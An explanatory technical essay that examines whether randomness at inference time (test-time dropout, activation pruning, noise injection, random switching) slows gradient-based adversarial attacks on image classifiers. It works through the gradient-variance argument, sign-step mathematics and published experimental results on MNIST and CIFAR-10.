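# Why randomness at inference time can hinder gradient-based adversarial attacks: the gradient-variance argument and its limits

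## How does a gradient-based attack work, and where can a network be random?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set bound, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The usual examples are photographs. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a king penguin that an image classifier labels a chihuahua after a pattern too faint to notice is added. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also mentions malicious programs that evade a malware detector.

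Some defences against such attacks make the neural network random each time it runs. The network might drop some of its internal units, add noise, or switch between alternative parts, so the same photograph submitted twice passes through two slightly different networks. One explanation of why this should help, called the gradient-variance argument, is that the randomness makes the attacker's main tool, the gradient, noisy.

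### From the gradient to an attack

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, $x$, and computes a score for each class. A loss function $L$ measures how badly those scores fit the correct label $y$, and is higher when the model gives $y$ less probability. Engineers train a network by differentiating the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusting them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and differentiates with respect to the pixel values. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel value, or 3,072 entries for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The sign of an entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how quickly.

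The attacker tries to make the loss as large as possible without leaving an allowed set, which researchers usually define by a maximum distance from the original input. Under the $L_\infty$ distance, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $L_2$ distance, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common $L_\infty$ limit for small colour images is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

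For a small change $r$ to the input $x$, the loss is roughly $L(x) + r \cdot g$, where $g$ is the input gradient. The attacker cannot change $L(x)$, so they maximise the sum of the products $r_i g_i$ while keeping every $r_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) explain in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* that the best choice moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. The loss then rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so thousands of individually invisible changes can add up to a wrong label. Because this step uses only the signs, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, and an error in the gradient weakens the attack only where it flips a sign.

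That single step is the fast gradient sign method. It relies on a straight-line approximation that holds only close to $x$, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write essentially as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

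Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. In the $L_\infty$ case, the projection takes any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ and moves it to the nearest permitted value. (The method is called descent because it descends the negative loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.) *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, uses a limit of 8/255, a step of 0.005 and 100 steps. With those settings, a pixel value that moves the same way every time reaches its limit on the seventh step. The other 93 steps allow the attack to change direction as the gradient changes.

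Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. But their networks were deterministic, so the gradient at a given point was the same on every run. In a randomised network, it varies between runs.

The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the network output the attacker's target class. It uses gradient descent to minimise the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times a term for how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. A binary search picks $c$, ideally the smallest value that still produces the target label.

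### Where the randomness enters

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, write a randomised network as $f(x, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for everything random. Each draw of $\theta$ gives one ordinary network with ordinary gradients. This notation covers all the defences below, which differ in what $\theta$ controls.

A network can randomize its input. Xie and colleagues take an image 299 pixels wide and high, resize it to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, and place it at a random position on a blank square 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible patterns for each image. They use the existing classifier without retraining it.

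Randomness can also affect the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The best-known case is dropout, which deletes each unit in a layer with a fixed probability. Engineers normally use it only in training, to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) keeps dropout on at test time and scales up the surviving units to compensate. Its network for small colour images has 256 units in the affected layer, so there are $2^{256}$ possible sub-networks. The stochastic activation pruning of Dhillon and colleagues samples units with probability proportional to the size of their activation, deletes those that are never sampled, and rescales the rest so that each activation keeps its original value on average. Because large activations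 tend to survive, the method works on a network that has already been trained. A third method adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer (the layers that scan an image for local patterns). *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this defence and compares it with its own.

The weights can be random. A Bayesian neural network holds a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and it samples a new set each time it is used. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) turns such networks into a defence by adding training penalties that diversify how the output varies with the input.

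Finally, the randomness can come from choosing among separately trained parts. In random switching, the 2019 proposal, each block of the network contains several parallel channels with the same structure but different weights, and a switch picks one channel per block at run time. With two blocks, ten channels per block give 100 possible paths and thirty give 900. Training aims to make every path a competent classifier.

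Random switching, unlike dropout and noise, has no obvious fixed version for an attacker to target, because no path has a special status. Wang and colleagues (2019) count this as one of its main advantages. With dropout, an attacker can compute an adversarial example on the same network with dropout switched off, then submit it to the random one. This is a fixed-randomness attack, a category that also includes attacks on any single frozen draw.

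### The attacked network, the expected loss and the prediction

With an ordinary network, the attacker differentiates the same function that classifies the perturbed input. If the network is random, the attacker may differentiate one random draw of it while another draw classifies the input. The average over all draws is a third function, generally different from both.

The network the attacker differentiates depends on the attacker's own random draws. It may use one fixed draw, a new draw at each step, or an average over several draws.

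*The expected loss*, $\mathbb{E}_\theta[L(f(x,\theta), y)]$, is the loss averaged over all possible draws. It is a fixed function of the image with nothing random left in it, and its gradient is as steady as that of any ordinary network. Nobody can usually compute it exactly, since that would mean running every sub-network. PGD with a new draw at each step still climbs it in a rough way, because each noisy gradient is correct on average. (Taking the sign of a noisy gradient spoils this exactness somewhat.)

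The defender's prediction comes from random draws that the attacker has not seen, and defenders differ in how they make it. Xie and colleagues classify each image with a single random pattern, while Dhillon and colleagues average the outputs of several passes. Däubener and Fischer note that one version of randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to the input, predicts the most probable label, which amounts to a vote over many draws.

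Whether a random network predicts from one draw or by a vote over many affects how often it is wrong, even when the network and the image stay the same. Suppose an altered image fools one draw in three, and the other two give the correct label. A single-draw prediction is wrong a third of the time, while a vote over a few hundred draws is almost never wrong.

The expected loss also differs from the loss of the averaged prediction. If one draw gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the two cross-entropy losses (the negative logarithms of those probabilities) average 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. An attacker who follows the gradient of one quantity is therefore not quite following the gradient of the other. Däubener and Fischer point out that the two gradients agree in general only when the loss is linear.

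The standard way to aim at the expected loss is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects, where the random element was the camera angle, the lighting and the like. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned it on randomised defences. Before each step the attacker takes $n$ fresh draws and averages their gradients:

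$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\left(f(x,\theta_i), y\right) \approx \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L\left(f(x,\theta), y\right)\right].$$

The average then replaces the single gradient in the PGD update. Dhillon and colleagues describe using this estimate as the natural way to attack their own defence. Lee, Kim and Lee (2021), in *GradDiv*, call such gradients "proxy gradients". The term fits because the attacker wants the gradient of the network that will do the classifying but has to use a substitute.

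### What counts as success against a random model

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and how the defence generates its randomness, but not the next draw. With dropout, the attacker knows which layer drops units and at what rate. Security research generally assumes that the attacker knows how a defence works, but Carlini and colleagues allow the draw to stay secret because, like a cryptographic key, it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. They contrast this with a defence that adds one fixed random vector to every output, since an attacker could recover that vector by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

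An ordinary network gives an altered image the same label every time, but a random network may not, so an attack on it succeeds with some probability. Athalye and colleagues, in their 2017 work on physical objects, call this probability "adversariality" when the goal is a particular wrong class, and estimate it from 1,000 random transformations of each flat image. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, is therefore an average over random draws as well as images. So is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The two add up to 100% only if researchers compute them on the same images and count any wrong label as a success. If an attack aims for "rifle" and the model wrongly answers "baseball", robust accuracy falls but the attack success rate does not rise.

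Some of the lost accuracy may come from the randomness itself rather than from an attack. Xie and colleagues chose 5,000 images that all their networks classified correctly. When they added random resizing and padding, accuracy on these images fell to between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network, even without an attack.

Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. The SecML-Torch tutorial runs PGD on a deterministic network with a very jagged loss. One implementation leaves robust accuracy at 100%, while another, which returns the best point it found instead of the last one, lowers it to 60%. The sample is only five images, but the network and the main settings are identical, so the first implementation clearly overstated the network's robustness.

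An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If an altered image fools the network on one random draw in ten, a single submission usually fails, but 22 independent submissions give the attacker about a 90% chance of at least one success. A system with a reported attack success rate of 10% can therefore be fairly safe or nearly useless, depending on whether the attacker may try again and whether the defender takes a vote over several draws.

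### The gradient-variance argument

Wang and colleagues proposed the gradient-variance argument in 2018 to explain their results with defensive dropout. In a randomised network, the input gradient for the same image changes with each random draw, so each step of an attack follows a direction that is partly noise. Higher gradient variance makes it harder for stochastic gradient descent to find an adversarial example, which lowers the attack success rate.

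This could mean that adversarial examples are harder to find or that fewer exist. The 2018 wording supports only the first reading. The 2019 paper on random switching, by an overlapping group, argues that a successful attack must find a weakness common to all variants of the network, which would make adversarial examples both rarer and harder to find. But an attack doesn't need to fool every variant. When a prediction uses a single random draw, the attack succeeds if the image fools that draw. A claim that a random network has fewer adversarial examples therefore has to specify how many draws an image must fool to count as one.

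Mądry and colleagues had already distinguished a model without adversarial examples from one whose adversarial examples are hard to find. Carlini and colleagues warn that a failed attack does not show that a model has no adversarial examples, because of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients can defeat an attack without removing any adversarial examples. An attacker with a better method or more computing time may still find them.

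## Why would noisy gradients slow an attack down?

Suppose an attacker computes the input gradient of a random network on a single draw. For pixel value $i$, the gradient has an entry $g_i$, which splits into two parts:

$$g_i = m_i + \xi_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is the average of that entry over all possible draws, which is also the derivative of the expected loss with respect to that pixel value. The remainder, $\xi_i$, is noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s_i$ across draws. If the attacker averages the gradients of $n$ independent draws, as EOT does, $m_i$ stays the same and the standard deviation of the noise falls to $s_i/\sqrt{n}$.

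According to the gradient-variance argument, the randomness $\xi$ slows the attacker's ascent on the expected loss. The size of the slowdown depends on the kind of step the attack takes.

### The standard bound for noisy gradients

People who train neural networks face the same problem, since they usually estimate the gradient of the training loss from a small random batch of examples. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved the now-standard result for functions that need not be convex, and so may have many separate valleys. Their method minimises a function $F$, which for an attacker is the expected loss with its sign flipped.

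They assume that the gradient of $F$ changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$ as $x$ moves, that the sampled gradient is correct on average, and that its total variance (the sum of $s_i^2$ over all pixel values) is at most $\sigma^2$. A step of size $\gamma$ against the sampled gradient then changes $F$, on average, by at most

$$-\left(\gamma - \tfrac{\kappa\gamma^2}{2}\right)\|\nabla F\|^2 + \tfrac{\kappa\gamma^2}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

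The $\|\nabla F\|^2$ term is progress, and the $\sigma^2$ term is the progress lost to noise. The noise would cancel out on average if the slope were constant, but on a curved surface it reduces progress by an amount that grows with the square of the random push. Shrinking the step reduces the noise term faster than it reduces the progress, because the noise term depends on $\gamma^2$ and the progress mostly on $\gamma$. An attack with noisy gradients therefore needs smaller steps, and more of them.

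Adding up $N$ steps with a well-chosen constant step size, Ghadimi and Lan obtain

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(x_R)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa D^2}{N} + \frac{2D\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $x_R$ is a point picked at random from those the search visited, and $D^2 = 2(F(x_1)-F^*)/\kappa$ measures how far $F$ starts above its lowest value $F^*$. To see what the variance term does, set $\kappa$ and $D$ to 1. Without noise, 100 steps bring the right-hand side down to 0.01. With $\sigma = 1$, the same guarantee takes about 40,000 steps, and with $\sigma = 2$ about 160,000. Once the noise term dominates, the number of steps grows in proportion to the variance.

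Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, apply a convex version of this result to attacks on networks that randomly transform their input, and conclude that an attacker should want low-variance gradients. That is reasonable advice, but the bound is only an upper limit on how badly the search can do. A larger $\sigma$ weakens the guarantee without proving that any particular attack gets slower. (For convex functions, Ghadimi and Lan point out that no method can improve on the noise term in general, so the slowdown is at least real in the hardest cases.)

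### Where an attack departs from the theorem

The theorem describes a long, unconstrained search that moves along the raw gradient. A PGD attack is usually short, stays inside a small region, and uses only the gradient's signs.

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a seven-step PGD attack, with the usual limit of 8/255, on a non-random classifier of small colour images. The classifier's training had included adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy fell to 46.7% after three steps and 43.2% after seven. A result about how the error shrinks as $N$ grows gives little guidance when an attack takes so few steps.

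By the seventh step, 86.9% of the pixel values were at the edge of their allowed range. The theorem doesn't limit the values this way, and it measures success by how small the gradient becomes, which is the wrong measure for an attack that ends at the edge of the range. With a linear loss, the best attack pushes every value to its limit, where the gradient is exactly as large as at the start. Even without a limit, a small gradient shows only that the search has reached a flat region, where the classifier may still be correct.

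The sign step matters most for the argument. Noise doesn't change the average step of an attack that moves along the raw gradient, since the average of $g$ is $m$. It does change the average step once the attack takes signs, because averaging the signs of $g$ doesn't give the sign of $m$. An attacker can't easily drop the sign step either. Sitawarin and colleagues found that signed gradients made their attacks on random networks much stronger.

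### One sign step under noise

Take a pixel value whose mean gradient $m$ is positive, so that raising it raises the expected loss. PGD moves it the right way whenever $m + \xi$ is positive. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, this happens with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, give an equivalent formula in their analysis of Adam, a popular training algorithm. A correct move gains one step and a wrong move loses one, so the average progress, as a fraction of a full step, is

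$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|m|}{s}\right) - \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{|m|}{s}\right)\right] = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{|m|}{s}\right) - 1.$$

The only thing that enters this formula is $|m|/s$, the signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging $n$ draws before taking the sign multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the noise is ten times as large as the mean, so that the ratio for one draw is 0.1:

| Draws averaged per step | Ratio after averaging | Chance of moving the right way | Average progress per step |
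|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 2 | 98% | 95% |

With one draw, the pixel value moves almost at random. Ten draws triple its progress but take ten times the computation, and a hundred draws give about two-thirds of the progress an attacker would make with the exact gradient.

The table also gives the cost of averaging in general. To reach 68% of full progress, the averaged ratio $\sqrt{n}\,|m|/s$ has to equal 1, so the attacker needs

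$$n = \left(\frac{s}{|m|}\right)^2$$

draws per step. Noise ten times the mean requires 100 draws, and noise a hundred times the mean requires 10,000. A more ambitious target changes the constant but not the square. For 95% progress the attacker needs about four times as many draws.

An image has thousands of pixel values, each with its own ratio $|m_i|/s_i$. To a first approximation, a step of size $\alpha$ raises the expected loss by $\alpha$ times the sum of $|m_i|\,(2\Phi(|m_i|/s_i)-1)$. Where the noise is similar everywhere, most of the wrong moves fall on pixel values with small $|m_i|$, which have little effect on the loss. For example, if two pixel values have noise of 1 and means of 0.1 and 1, the first makes 8% of full progress and the second 68%. Together they achieve 63% of the possible rise in loss, because the pixel value with the more reliable sign also has the larger effect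 on the loss.

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies sign steps in training by treating many tiny steps as continuous motion with random jitter. It finds that noise makes almost no difference once the ratio of gradient to noise exceeds about 2.1. When the ratio is small, speed is proportional to it, with a factor of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8. For plain gradient steps of a fixed size, noise adds jitter but does not slow the average motion. This fits with Ghadimi and Lan's bound, in which jitter forces the search to take smaller steps. Noise therefore slows a sign-based attack directly, but it slows an attack that uses raw gradients only when the attacker shortens the steps to control the jitter.

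### When the noise is not Gaussian

The numbers above assume Gaussian noise, which a random network may not produce. *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any noise with mean zero, the chance of a wrong sign is at most $s/|m|$. This bound is low when the gradient is large compared with the noise, but useless when the gradient is small. When $|m|/s$ is 0.1, for example, the bound is 10, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

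Assuming that the noise is symmetric and has a single peak gives a much stronger guarantee. The chance of a wrong sign then stays below one half, and for ratios up to about 1.15 the average progress is at least $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, times the ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, this is at least 5.8% of a full step, compared with 8% for Gaussian noise. Within this family, the exact shape of the noise only modestly changes how much it slows the attack.

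Lopsided noise, however, can make the sign of a gradient wrong most of the time. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient that equals 50 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. Its mean is 4.1, so the right move is up, but an attacker who follows the sign of a single draw moves down 90% of the time. Taking more single-draw steps makes this worse, because the errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (2019) excludes such cases by assuming that each sign is right more than half the time.

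Averaging the draws before taking the sign quickly makes a wrong sign less likely. In this example, the average of 20 draws is negative only if none of them is the large value, which happens 12% of the time. With 50 draws, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

This could matter for defences that switch among separately trained parts, where a few paths might have large gradients and the rest small opposing ones. In their 2019 work on random switching, Wang and colleagues plotted 200 sampled gradients for one randomly chosen pixel value. Dropout, activation pruning and Gaussian noise all gave a distribution with one peak, but the pattern was less clear for random switching. One pixel value is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that single-draw steps will work against every random network.

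### Many small steps also average the noise

If the noise is reasonably symmetric, an attacker does not have to average draws within a step. Suppose PGD takes $K$ steps with a new draw each time, and the mean and the noise stay about the same. Progress in the right direction grows in proportion to $K$, while the random drift grows only as $\sqrt{K}$. With a mean-to-noise ratio of 0.1, after 100 steps a pixel value has moved 8 steps the right way on average, give or take 10. After 10,000 steps it has moved about 800, give or take 100.

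When the signal-to-noise ratio $|m|/s$ is low, an attacker who takes the sign of each gradient before averaging needs about 1.57 times as many draws as one who averages the raw gradients first. The progress of $K$ sign steps divided by their drift is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{K}\,|m|/s$, whereas averaging the $K$ raw gradients first would give $\sqrt{K}\,|m|/s$. The ratio for sign steps is therefore about 0.8 times as large, and because it grows with the square root of the number of draws, making up the difference takes $\pi/2$ times as many. This increase is small compared with the hundredfold increases in the table.

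For raw gradient steps, even this penalty disappears from the standard bound. Bernstein and colleagues show that $K$ steps with $K$ draws each have the same guarantee as $K^2$ steps with one draw each, if the single-draw steps are suitably smaller. Däubener and Fischer observe that an iterative attack already samples new noise at every step, so a few draws per step may be enough.

The limit on each pixel value complicates matters, since a value cannot drift 800 steps if its limit is only a few steps away. Suppose the limit is six steps from the original value, roughly as in the SecML-Torch settings, and the ratio is again 0.1. Treating the pixel value as a random walk that stops at each edge until a step takes it back, one can work out where it ends up on average:

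- After 100 single-draw steps, it is about 35% of the way to the correct limit.
- After 100 steps that each average 10 draws, it is about 75% of the way.
- After 1,000 single-draw steps, each a tenth as long, it is about 85% of the way.

The second and third attacks each compute 1,000 gradients, and the one with shorter steps does slightly better here. Shorter steps help by making each random push small compared with the allowed range. Adding steps without shortening them gains almost nothing, because by 100 steps the walk has already settled into its long-run pattern. Averaging can still be faster, because a computer can process the draws for one step in parallel but has to take the steps in order.

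Momentum is a compromise between the two methods. It replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones, which smooths the noise without extra draws. However, Bernstein and colleagues note that older gradients come from points the search has already left, so a long average introduces its own error.

The theory therefore predicts that attacks on randomized networks will need far more computation than attacks on ordinary ones. Ten steps of PGD usually come close to the best known result on an ordinary network, but the strongest attack by Sitawarin and colleagues on a random-transformation defence needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy stopped falling. This result is consistent with the prediction, but it does not isolate the effect of gradient noise, because random transformations also change the loss that the attacker is trying to increase.

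### The variance alone is not enough

Multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred but leaves every sign unchanged, so PGD takes the same steps. The variance alone therefore cannot determine how hard a network is to attack.

Suppose a typical gradient entry has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in one network, and a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in another. The first network has a hundred times the gradient variance, yet a single-draw sign step makes 95% of full progress on it and only 8% on the second. In their 2018 work on defensive dropout, Wang and colleagues called larger gradient variance the key to the defence. On this analysis, that can hold only if the networks they compared had mean gradients of similar size, or at least ones that did not grow with the noise.

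Däubener and Fischer reach a similar conclusion for attacks under the $L_2$ distance, which depend on the direction of the whole gradient rather than the signs of its components. They consider the angle between the attacker's direction and the gradient of the draw later used to classify the image. They conjecture that the expected angle increases with the variance and decreases as the mean gradient gets longer, and simulations with pairs of random 1,000-dimensional vectors were consistent with this. They add that the angle stays above zero however many draws the attacker averages, because the classifying draw has its own noise.

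That remaining angle is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the noise in the classifying draw averages out. To first order, a change $\delta$ to the image raises the loss of a random draw by $\delta \cdot m$ on average, so an attacker who knows $m$ exactly already knows the best small change for raising the expected loss. The noise still makes the outcome of any one attempt less predictable.

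Variance can still be a useful proxy when the mean gradients are comparable. Sitawarin and colleagues also measured how often the sign of a sampled gradient matched that of the mean gradient, which estimates the probability $\Phi(|m|/s)$ directly. In their experiments, this rate was highly correlated with the variance. But they were comparing attacks on the same kind of defence, and two different defences may differ as much in their mean gradients as in their noise.

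### Noise can also help the search

An attack without noise can climb to the nearest peak of the loss and stay there, even if that peak is low. *An Alternative View* (Kleinberg and Li, 2018) argues that gradient descent with noise behaves as if it were running on a smoothed version of the function. It can therefore escape sharp, narrow local optima if the gradients around them point, on average, towards a better solution. The step size and the amount of noise determine how wide an optimum it can escape.

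*Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients* (2022) illustrates this with the function $x^2 + 10x\sin(x)$, which has its lowest points near $\pm 4.7$ and many shallower dips. Over 1,000 runs, ordinary gradient descent usually got stuck in a poor dip, while a version with random perturbations could escape, and larger perturbations made escape easier.

If a defence adds Gaussian noise to the input, its expected loss is exactly the original network's loss averaged over a neighbourhood of each image. An attacker who averages gradients over enough draws of the noise may therefore climb a smoother surface than the undefended network's loss. How much this helps the attacker depends on how many poor local maxima the original loss has. Mądry and colleagues found tightly clustered final losses, which suggests that networks like theirs have few. The noise is more likely to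 help an attacker when the original loss is jagged.

These results don't show whether a random network has fewer adversarial examples. Suppose we add random noise to the gradients an attacker gets from an ordinary classifier, but leave its predictions unchanged. Every calculation above still applies, so single-draw steps make slower progress and the attacker needs about $(s/|m|)^2$ draws to compensate. But the classifier labels every image as before, so its adversarial examples are the same. In a real random network, the randomness changes the predictions as well as the gradients, and only the change in predictions can add or remove adversarial examples.

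## What did the measurements behind the argument find?

In experiments from 2018, Wang and colleagues found that dropout at test time stopped more attacks than activation pruning did and produced more scattered gradients. The 2019 paper on random switching has the most direct evidence, a table listing the spread of the gradients in nine networks and the share of attacks that failed against each.

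The experiments used two standard image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cars and birds.

### Dropout at test time

The 2018 networks had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones and an output layer. Dropout acted only on the first fully connected layer. The defender trains the network for the best accuracy, then raises the test-time dropout rate in steps until accuracy falls to the lowest level they will accept. The attacker computes gradients on freshly sampled sub-networks.

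On MNIST, Wang and colleagues tried three attacks, each aiming for a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran 100 gradient steps for each of ten values of the constant $c$. A saliency-map attack repeatedly changed the most influential pixels. The fast gradient sign method took its single step, with a limit of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Their success rates were:

| Test-time dropout rate | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Saliency-map attack | Fast gradient sign method |
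|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.67% | 22.74% |
| 0.1 | 24.66% | 60.56% | 21.89% |
| 0.3 | 24.00% | 43.78% | 20.67% |
| 0.5 | 13.89% | 35.67% | 19.56% |
| 0.7 | not reported | 26.78% | 16.44% |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 43.33% of the time against dropout and 77.78% of the time against activation pruning. The two networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images (77% and 76.39%), but the pruned network had used less dropout in training. When both networks were trained with a dropout rate of 0.7, the attack's success rate against pruning rose to 85.56%.

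These CIFAR-10 success rates are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests 90 attacks per setting, perhaps ten images each attacked toward nine wrong labels. Each rate would then have a standard error of about five percentage points, or more if attacks on the same image tend to succeed or fail together. A 34-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues plotted gradients for a single CIFAR-10 image. They picked five of the 3,072 gradient entries and sampled each 50 times, at five dropout rates and then with pruning. The histograms became lower and wider as the dropout rate rose, while those for pruning were narrow. Wang and colleagues call the larger variance "the key for the improved defense effects".

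The widening follows almost directly from how dropout works. At a dropout rate $r$, a unit survives with probability $1-r$, and the network then multiplies its output by $1/(1-r)$. This random multiplier averages 1 and has variance

$$\frac{1}{1-r} - 1 = \frac{r}{1-r},$$

which is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1, 1 at a rate of 0.5 and 2.3 at a rate of 0.7. If everything after the dropped layer were linear, the mean gradient would stay the same while its variance grew in this proportion. Real networks aren't linear, but the mean probably changes much less than the noise does. Comparing dropout rates on one trained network is therefore a reasonable way to vary the signal-to-noise ratio.

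The comparison with pruning is harder to interpret because the narrow histograms describe pruning at only one setting and for one image. If pruning samples units $k$ times, a unit with a share $p$ of the layer's total activation survives with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With 100 samples, a unit with 5% of the activation survives 99.4% of the time, and one with 0.5% survives 39% of the time. Raising $k$ makes the network nearly deterministic, and lowering it deletes many more units.

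The MNIST results also fit the explanation poorly. The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and has no later steps in which to average out the noise, so noisy gradients should hurt it most. Yet a dropout rate of 0.5 lowered its success rate by only about a seventh, while Carlini and Wagner's attack lost six-sevenths of its successes. (The networks differed slightly, with a training dropout rate of 0.7 for the single-step attack and 0.3 for the other.)

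A likelier reason is that Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that produces the target label, so its examples tend to lie barely across the decision boundary. A new random draw shifts the boundary slightly, and the example may no longer get the target label. This would explain why a dropout rate of only 0.1 removed three-quarters of the successes and a rate of 0.3 removed hardly any more. Raising a confidence setting in the attack's loss can push examples further across the boundary, but the paper doesn't list that setting among its attack parameters.

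Some of the protection came from training with dropout, even without randomness at test time. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method succeeded 32.48% of the time against a network trained without dropout. It succeeded 15.87% of the time against a network that used dropout only in training, even though that network's gradient variance was zero. Adding test-time dropout at a rate of 0.3 lowered the success rate to 13.89%, so training accounted for about 17 of the 19 percentage points of improvement.

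### Switching among trained parts

*Block Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a simple version of random switching. The researchers train five networks separately, starting from different random weights, and cut each one after its first fully connected layer. The lower parts become five parallel channels sharing a new upper part. A short second round of training adapts the upper part to whichever channel is active.

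On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 22.2% of the time against the switching network and 93.3% of the time against activation pruning. The difference was smaller on MNIST, where the rates were 21.0% and 32.1%. Switching barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

The paper attributes the result to wider gradient distributions. It plots three gradient entries, sampled 100 times each, and finds one narrow peak for pruning but several widely spaced peaks for switching. For any fixed image, a five-channel network has only five possible gradients, so several peaks are expected. An attacker can compute all five and take their exact mean, which removes the gradient noise.

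The success rates suggest a different explanation, that the defence works because adversarial examples rarely transfer between channels. With five channels, the attack succeeded 22.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21.0% on MNIST, both close to one in five. With nine channels, the CIFAR-10 figure was 12.1%, close to one in nine. These are roughly the rates one would see if the attack could easily find an adversarial example for any one channel, but each example fooled only that channel. Gradient noise might also lower the success rate, but it wouldn't explain why the rate is close to one divided by the number of channels.

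Hierarchical random switching, the subject of the 2019 paper, uses several such blocks in a row. The code released with the paper, *Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, 2019), divides the CIFAR-10 network into two blocks by default. The first holds the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, and the second holds the other two layers. Training proceeds block by block.

The paper's table gives the standard deviation of the input gradient for nine networks, along with a "defence rate", the share of attacks that failed. Four of the nine were:

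| Network | Standard deviation of gradient | Defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base network, no randomness | 0 | 29.18% |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.7 | 0.5186 | 32.62% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.6413 | 39.92% |
| Switching, 30 × 30 channels | 0.7983 | 69.70% |

Across all nine networks, a larger standard deviation goes with a higher defence rate. The two rankings would be very unlikely to match perfectly by chance if the networks were unrelated, but they belong to only a few families. Raising a dropout rate or adding channels increases the gradient noise and makes the network's predictions vary more, so several versions of one defence don't count as separate tests. If the table amounted to four families in an arbitrary order, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

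The improvement is also very uneven. Going from no randomness to a standard deviation of 0.52 adds about 3 points to the defence rate, while the next 0.1 above Gaussian noise adds about 21. Some steepening is expected, because noise has little effect on sign steps until it reaches about half the size of the mean gradient, but this rise is surprisingly steep. Noise in the 30 × 30 switching network is only 24% larger than in the Gaussian-noise network. If their mean gradients were equal and the noise had a similar shape, a sign step would make at most a fifth less progress, and an attacker could make up for it with about 55% more draws. But the attack success rate halved, from about 60% to 30%. A modest loss of progress could cause such a drop if many images were on the verge of being fooled, but some difference between the defences other than noise seems a more plausible cause.

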